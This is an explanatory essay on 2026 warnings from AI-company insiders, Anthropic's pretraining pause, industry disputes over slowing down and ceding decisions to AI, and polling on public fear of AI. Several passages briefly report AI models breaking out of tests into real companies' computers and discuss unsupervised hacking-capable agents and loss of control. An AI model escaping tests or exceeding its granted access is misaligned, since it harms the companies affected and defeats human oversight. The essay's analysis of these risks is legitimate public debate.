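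In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements not to criticise them, to tolerate open criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

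Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names. That makes it harder to judge what they knew, but it is some evidence for their complaint that speaking openly was risky. The letter was easier to assess than most warnings because people could support its requests without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who phrased their fears carefully for the press were more frightened in private.

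Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, so he would bear part of any financial damage from his post. It is hard to find a selfish motive, apart from a wish for attention.

It is less clear what Coxon knew, but after three years at the two companies he was well placed to report what his colleagues feared, and some of them backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that senior employees were generally the most worried.

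Coxon had less evidence for his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", which is a reasonable prediction from someone who had felt that pressure.

No employee can observe whether AI will kill everyone. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", and his estimate was about systems nobody had built. His most useful statement was that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee is in a good position to know this, and has little reason to invent it shortly before his employer sells shares to the public.

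By 9 September Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and by the next day more than 150 million, according to Fortune (2026). X can count the same person several times, and many people who scrolled past the post will not have read it. Leike's 2024 post had 6.1 million views.

### Robinson and Bengio

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and need the rigour of a nuclear plant.

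Robinson criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

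Learning from failure has worked well in aviation, where investigators study each crash and the industry changes its rules. It works only if the survivors can recover from the failures. Of the recent warnings, Robinson's is the best evidence about a company, because he described a process he had taken part in a dozen times, and an investigator with access could check his account. After three and a half years he had probably earned some shares, so leaving may have cost him less than it cost Coxon.

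Yoshua Bengio has never worked for a leading AI company, but he trained some of the people who do. In an open letter to them on 8 October, Bengio (2026) urged those who put safety first to leave. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the danger because he loved the research. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

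Bengio disclosed his own interest. He wants safety researchers to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

The usual objection to leaving an AI company is that less careful people would replace those who left. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel caught between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm. Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR, which can evaluate companies from outside. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, returned in September to join its board, although he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

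Both choices can make sense. A director can vote against a launch, while a junior researcher may only make a dangerous product slightly easier to sell. Bengio's advice is most convincing for people who don't influence a company's decisions but whose absence would slow it down. It is less convincing for someone like Hubinger, whose public statement mattered largely because he still worked there.

### Why the alarm came only then

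Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given odds of disaster at least as high as Hubinger's, some of them years earlier. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views in two days, roughly one hundredth of what Coxon's got overnight.

More capable AI is part of the explanation, because the claim that machines could overpower people sounds less absurd once AI can do a skilled programmer's work for a day without help. But AI had been improving for years, and it didn't improve enough between February and September to become a hundred times more frightening.

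That summer AI models had also broken out of tests and into real companies' computers, which gave readers an example of what losing control might mean. Yet *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement that followed one of the break-ins in July, caused far less alarm. It did not mention extinction, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone.

The wording therefore probably mattered a good deal, and so did Hubinger's reply. When someone resigns, the company can usually dismiss them as disgruntled, but this time a senior employee agreed within hours and added a number. Axios points out that researchers may use 10 percent as shorthand for great uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff.

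Anthropic's expected share sale gave investors and financial reporters a reason to care about the post, but it doesn't explain why so many other people did. Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres, which had become widespread only that spring, because people who already disliked the industry were ready to believe the worst about it.

He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A small accident, such as which popular accounts share a post first, can start one. A cascade explains the suddenness better than the other explanations. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

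There has been only one such surge, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The most plausible account is that the summer's events and the dislike of data centres had made people receptive, and that plain words, confirmed from inside the company, then triggered the surge.

### The charge of marketing

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would benefit them as the dominant companies. Both companies were preparing to sell shares when Coxon posted (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026), which made the charge tempting. Anthropic's prospectus reportedly acknowledges existential risks from AI (Radar Digital, *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, 2026), but this is weak evidence for either side, since companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

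The charge of marketing is a poor explanation for the September warnings. Coxon gave up his shares and accused Anthropic of recklessness, which is unlikely to promote the company. Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, says Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months. Misleading reporters in that way would take a large and disciplined conspiracy.

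The charge is stronger against companies than against employees. Chief executives who say that AI is dangerously powerful are also telling investors that it is powerful. They might say this whether or not they were worried, so their warnings are little evidence that they are worried.

Rules could also help the big companies, because a start-up would find it harder than Google to pay for a specialised legal department. But the cost of chips already keeps nearly all start-ups from training the most capable models, so rules aimed at those models would add little to the barrier. It is best to look at what a company asks for. In November Amodei proposed a compulsory wait before a company uses its newest model to improve the next one, which would restrain the leaders and give followers time to catch up. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, according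 to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company hoping to write the rules for its own benefit would normally prefer a single national law. His calls for compulsory audits fit that motive better, since a large company can more easily afford them.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, a harsh critic of the companies, argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent that has hacking tools and few safeguards and runs for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop building such agents while losing almost no revenue, and he does not think profit is their motive. He suspects they continue because many of their leaders and staff believe that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

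Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent. His proposal doesn't depend on that doubt, because a system can do great harm without being superintelligent. But he probably underestimates how much companies would lose by adopting the proposal. Customers pay for agents that can work on long tasks unsupervised, and a company can't easily keep that ability while removing the persistence that worries him.

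If Newport is right about the motive, the warnings are sincere, but the people giving them could still be wrong and could also profit from what they believe.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei had called for slower development in an essay in September. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

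As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. He proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Two 2026 pieces estimate how much time such measures would gain: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Dewi Gould and J Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

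| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
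| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research | Lifland |

The waits gain so little time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Similarly, Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is paused. Lifland thinks two to three days is a little too low. All these numbers come from versions of the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so an error in that model would affect both analyses.

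Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing what Anthropic might lose to its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world would gain, so both may be right. The delay could also be worth more than a few days if Anthropic uses it to make its model weights much harder to steal.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished one pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026). This suggests that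 announcing the pause cost the company little, though one morning's trading isn't evidence of Amodei's motives.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Dario Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström, who thinks the driver should stop, changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

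In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he thinks people can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made the case with numbers, arguing that if a fast race has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in it and only 60 percent without, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. Bengio complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the power of advanced AI morally, and these claims can't all be true.

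### The antitrust suit

Companies could avoid this trap by slowing down together, but American law discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Benton warned of this problem on 11 September. A week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

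The complaint makes some economic sense, because customers lose if rivals agree to delay better products. But executives may voice the same opinion without having agreed on anything, and courts generally want evidence of an agreement. Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because the company decided on it alone.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to postpone their next models together, as a slowdown requires.

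### Handing decisions to AI

On 25 November the companies' leaders disagreed about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

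Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

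Axios had also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-and-death decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address them. Axios stood by its report. Wang and Altman had an obvious interest in making a competitor look sinister, and their own companies are also trying to automate much human work.

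Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a hospital that lets AI decide which patients to treat first, or a ministry that accepts an AI system's advice on every benefit claim because its staff can no longer check it. Each of these is a task, and a government that handed over enough of them would have little left to decide. Anthropic itself said that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code by September.

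## What the public thinks

The heads of rival AI companies all say that people should stay in charge of AI, and most Americans agree. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The result is less informative than it seems, because few people would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant.

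Other polls include harder questions. They all show that more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, but how worried people appear to be varies widely from poll to poll.

### How to read an AI poll

For a *probability sample*, a pollster picks people at random from the whole population, for instance by calling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. An open online panel takes anyone who signs up, often for a small payment, and some members lie or click through without reading. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one open-panel poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

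Roser therefore used only probability samples. In all five recent American surveys he found that met this standard, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. YouGov, whose polls are the source of many headlines about AI, uses a panel that anyone can join. Its figures are still useful for tracking changes in opinion, because a bias that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out.

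The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the sample does. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 37 percent chose "equally" and only 9 percent were mainly excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, while 9 percent chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac University Poll offers no middle answer. Its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 34 percent thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. That share was higher because people with mixed feelings had to choose a side, not because Americans had become more optimistic.

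Answers also depend on what the question is about. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about AI in science and technology, and 45 percent agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse. Roser's title is therefore a little too strong. In the same survey, 70 percent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52 percent expected valuable ones, which suggests that many people expect both.

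Polls can also make a worry look more important than it is, because asking about a danger brings it to mind. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Of the voters who did rank AI in their top two, only about a third thought extinction likely.

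Probably not all of the 27 percent meant it, since someone who expected everybody to die would presumably rank that above the price of groceries. Some had probably never thought about the question and gave an answer that sounded reasonable. Others may believe it but expect it to happen long after their own deaths, or see no candidate who would do anything about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

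### Eight years of polls

In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first detailed surveys of public opinion on AI, questioning 2,000 American adults through YouGov. They found that 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it. Respondents were more pessimistic about machines that could outperform a typical person at almost all paid work. Only 26 percent expected such machines to have good effects on humanity, while 34 percent expected bad effects, including 12 percent who expected extremely bad ones, possibly extinction.

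Those questions differ too much from later ones to form a single series, and Our World in Data, a research site, notes that comparable opinion data over long periods are rare. Pew's is the longest good series. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results for the country and for each age group:

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
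| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

In Pew's surveys, people concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in 2021 and by almost six to one in 2026. In 2021, Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)", the wording it has used since 2022. The change probably made little difference, since the answers in 2022 were nearly the same as in 2021.

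Almost all of the rise came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. The December survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had not tried it. By August, they could have read about Bing's chatbot telling a user it loved him, Hinton's departure from Google and two famous open letters warning about AI. Pew's data can't separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the warnings.

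Since then the national figure has hardly moved, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Worries about work may explain part of the rise among young people. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, and young workers may already be losing entry-level jobs to it.

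In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, though part of the increase came from people who had previously had no opinion.

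These results are consistent with Pew's flat trend, because Pew asks about a feeling, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to weigh harm against good. Someone can stay worried while changing their mind about whether the benefits outweigh the harm. The rises in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures show that opinion was already turning against AI before the warnings of September 2026.

### What changed in September

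Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month gave pollsters an unusual chance to test whether a burst of alarming news changes public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the total, 73 percent, to mean that most Americans believe such a risk exists. That is a fair reading, but the belief may be weak, because "could potentially" covers even a tiny chance and "somewhat concerned" can mean only mild worry.

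Quinnipiac's March release has no matching figure, so it is impossible to say how much of this concern was new. Both polls did ask whether people expected AI to do more harm or more good. In March, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, compared with 53 and 34 percent in September. The two-point drop is within the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points.

Views on the speed of AI also look stable. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent gave that answer in a February survey. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, while the published October answers leave almost no room for undecided people. If anything, this difference should have raised the October figure. YouGov (2026),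 which uses an open panel, had found 71 percent in May.

The most likely explanation is that the warnings drew attention to the danger of AI more than they changed people's opinions of it. Millions of Americans who already disliked AI spent part of September discussing whether it would kill them, but they had largely formed their overall opinion of the technology by then.

But Quinnipiac's repeated question is about day-to-day life, and people can start to fear extinction without changing their minds about whether AI helps with everyday tasks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, did report rising concern, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same trend in Britain. Opinion about the most serious risks may therefore have been less settled than opinion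 about AI in general.

Polls from October are consistent with the public having stayed gloomy after the first shock. Besides the poll on speed, an Ipsos survey of 9 to 13 October, which Roser includes, found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2 percent thought it was extremely good. Both polls came within about five weeks of Coxon's post, too soon to tell whether the alarm would last. Repeating The Argument's question about voters' top two issues would be the most useful next step for a pollster, since the 6 percent result dates from before the summer's break-ins became widely known.

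### How many people fear extinction

Anyone who wants a large or a small number can find one:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, 2023 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
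| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The highest figures come from September, but they also come from the questions with the mildest wording. A "moderate chance" of extinction might mean one in five, which is a much weaker claim than calling it "likely". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that 17 percent of respondents in Politico's poll were "almost certain" that AI could wipe people out, while 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The title goes too far, because someone who sees a moderate chance of a distant disaster is not necessarily terrified.

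A large sample can't fix this problem. YouGov asked 20,810 adults its 2023 question, enough to make chance errors tiny, but the 46% who were concerned about AI causing human extinction included the 27% of adults who were only "somewhat" concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

### Misuse, jobs and other fears

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33 percent were more concerned about the agents. AI researchers surveyed by University College London also named malicious use more often than any other concern.

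The 33 percent figure understates how many voters fear autonomous AI, because those who also worry about people misusing AI had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The distinction matters in practice because a law against using AI for fraud would address the larger group's fear of misuse but do nothing about a model that breaks into a company unprompted.

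Worries about more familiar harms are even more common. In March 2026 YouGov found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. About half as many feared that a technology would end the human race. YouGov asked about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of social media.

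On jobs, people are much more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In March, 70 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent. Workers aren't necessarily being wishful, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, most would still keep theirs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who is among the worried minority, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway near his home.

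Views also depend on what AI is used for. Americans thought by 64 to 27 percent that it would do more harm than good in education, but were evenly divided about health care. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. In many of them, people tended to accept AI that helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent wanted both a person and a machine to read their medical scans, even if the machine had been proved more accurate.

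### Slower, but not stopped

A September Quinnipiac University poll offered four views of what American AI companies should do. The most popular, chosen by 47 percent, was that they should slow down. Another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

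Other polls have found far more support for a halt. In Politico's poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough for development to pause. Almost a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found in its own poll that just under two thirds favoured an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. Support for a halt thus ranges from about a third of Americans to almost two thirds across polls, probably because many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers them one.

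The usual argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" helps explain the size of the majority. Still, in the October 2026 poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of protecting workers.

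Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included a compulsory "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips and more say for citizens over data centres. Someone can want all of these because of power bills, fraud or a general dislike of large companies, so support for regulation does not measure how many people fear extinction.

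### Whom people trust

In September, 45 percent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 29 percent answered "not so much". Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses in general at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, that figure had fallen from 30 to 20 percent in a year.

Yet only 26 percent of those in Politico's poll thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt, so many people must distrust these executives without dismissing their warnings. That is sensible, because a seller's warning about his own product may be believable even when his praise of it isn't.

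Many Americans want AI to be supervised but are unsure that anyone who could supervise it would do it well. In March, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and by October 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the subject. Few thought that either party would handle it better than the other. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ranked highest, and AI companies came fourth.

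### The parties change places

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* showed that the gap had closed by June 2025. A year later, 56 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49 percent of Republicans. The national share was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, so Republicans must have become less concerned while Democrats became more concerned.

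The change is sharper for concern about human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was practically unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

How far apart the two sides now are depends on the question:

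| Poll in 2026 | View | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
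| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

"Left" and "right" here mean Democrats and Republicans, except that Politico compared Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters, and one YouGov question compared liberals and conservatives. The parties nearly agree that AI is moving too fast, and differ most in how strongly they feel. In Quinnipiac's poll, the gap between them is 21 points for "very concerned" alone, but 11 points when "somewhat concerned" is included.

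One explanation is that people take their cue from politicians. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable views of them. The newspaper links this change to the new administration, which promotes AI and has removed earlier federal oversight. The timing fits, since Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats, but that gap disappeared within five months of Trump's return to office.

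Who delivers a warning may also affect how people respond to it. Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which is a little surprising given how few people say they trust AI executives and how popular Musk has been on the right. This was one firm's test of one argument, and a warning from a pastor or a general might have a quite different effect.

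Experience with the technology is a weaker explanation. According to YouGov (2026), very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71 percent versus 61 percent) but less likely to use it regularly (18 percent versus 28 percent). Regular use might make people calmer about AI, but it is at least as likely that people who dislike AI try it and then stop using it.

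Democrats and Republicans have also switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans. Such doubts tend to depend on who is in power, and might reverse after the next presidential election. Worry about AI itself may be just as changeable.

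### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, according to IT-Online, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The share was only 16 percent in South Korea and 19 percent in India, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*.

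Most of the South Koreans who were not worried probably had mixed feelings about AI rather than enthusiasm, since people who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries.

A year later Pew surveyed people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries and was growing in some places. Rich countries may be more concerned because their people have more office jobs to lose, while people in poorer countries may hope AI will provide medical care and teaching they lack. But this doesn't explain why South Korea, which is rich, is relatively calm, or why concern is as high in Brazil as in Italy, where incomes are higher.

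Brazil ranks among the most worried countries in one survey and among the most hopeful in another. In the second, described by GZERO Media (2026), Nigeria had the largest surplus of people expecting AI to be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazilians may be anxious about their daily lives but optimistic about society, or the two pollsters may have reached different groups of Brazilians. Country rankings call for even more caution than national polls, because translation and internet access vary between countries as well as opinion.

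Research on attitudes is also lopsided. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28 percent covered the United States and less than 6 percent covered India. Almost none asked about AGI. Evidence of the public's views on AGI therefore comes mostly from a few survey questions, nearly all of them put to Americans.

### Experts and the public

Pew published its best-known comparison of experts with the public in April 2025. In the second half of 2024, it had surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

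| | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, or because people who thought AI was harmful often chose other work. Knowledge alone doesn't seem to reassure people. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, half of the Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and such ratings are often wrong.

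The gap between experts and the public exists, but its size varies between surveys. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked a similar question about the next 20 years and found a much smaller gap. The two groups agreed almost exactly on regulation. An expert who is excited about AI in medicine can still think the government is doing too little to make it safe.

### Worried people who use AI anyway

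People are using AI more even though they say they are afraid of it, so one could argue that their fears matter little. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use is rising while views of AI lean negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, but only 21 percent trusted its answers most or almost all of the time.

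This is good evidence that people will use a convenient product despite their worries, but it does little to show that those worries are insincere. Drivers can want stricter speed limits and still drive. A student who gives up ChatGPT will not make superintelligence any less likely, but may get worse marks than classmates who keep it, and many employees have no choice about using AI. Finding out whether people mean what they say about AI policy requires looking at how they vote, give money or campaign.

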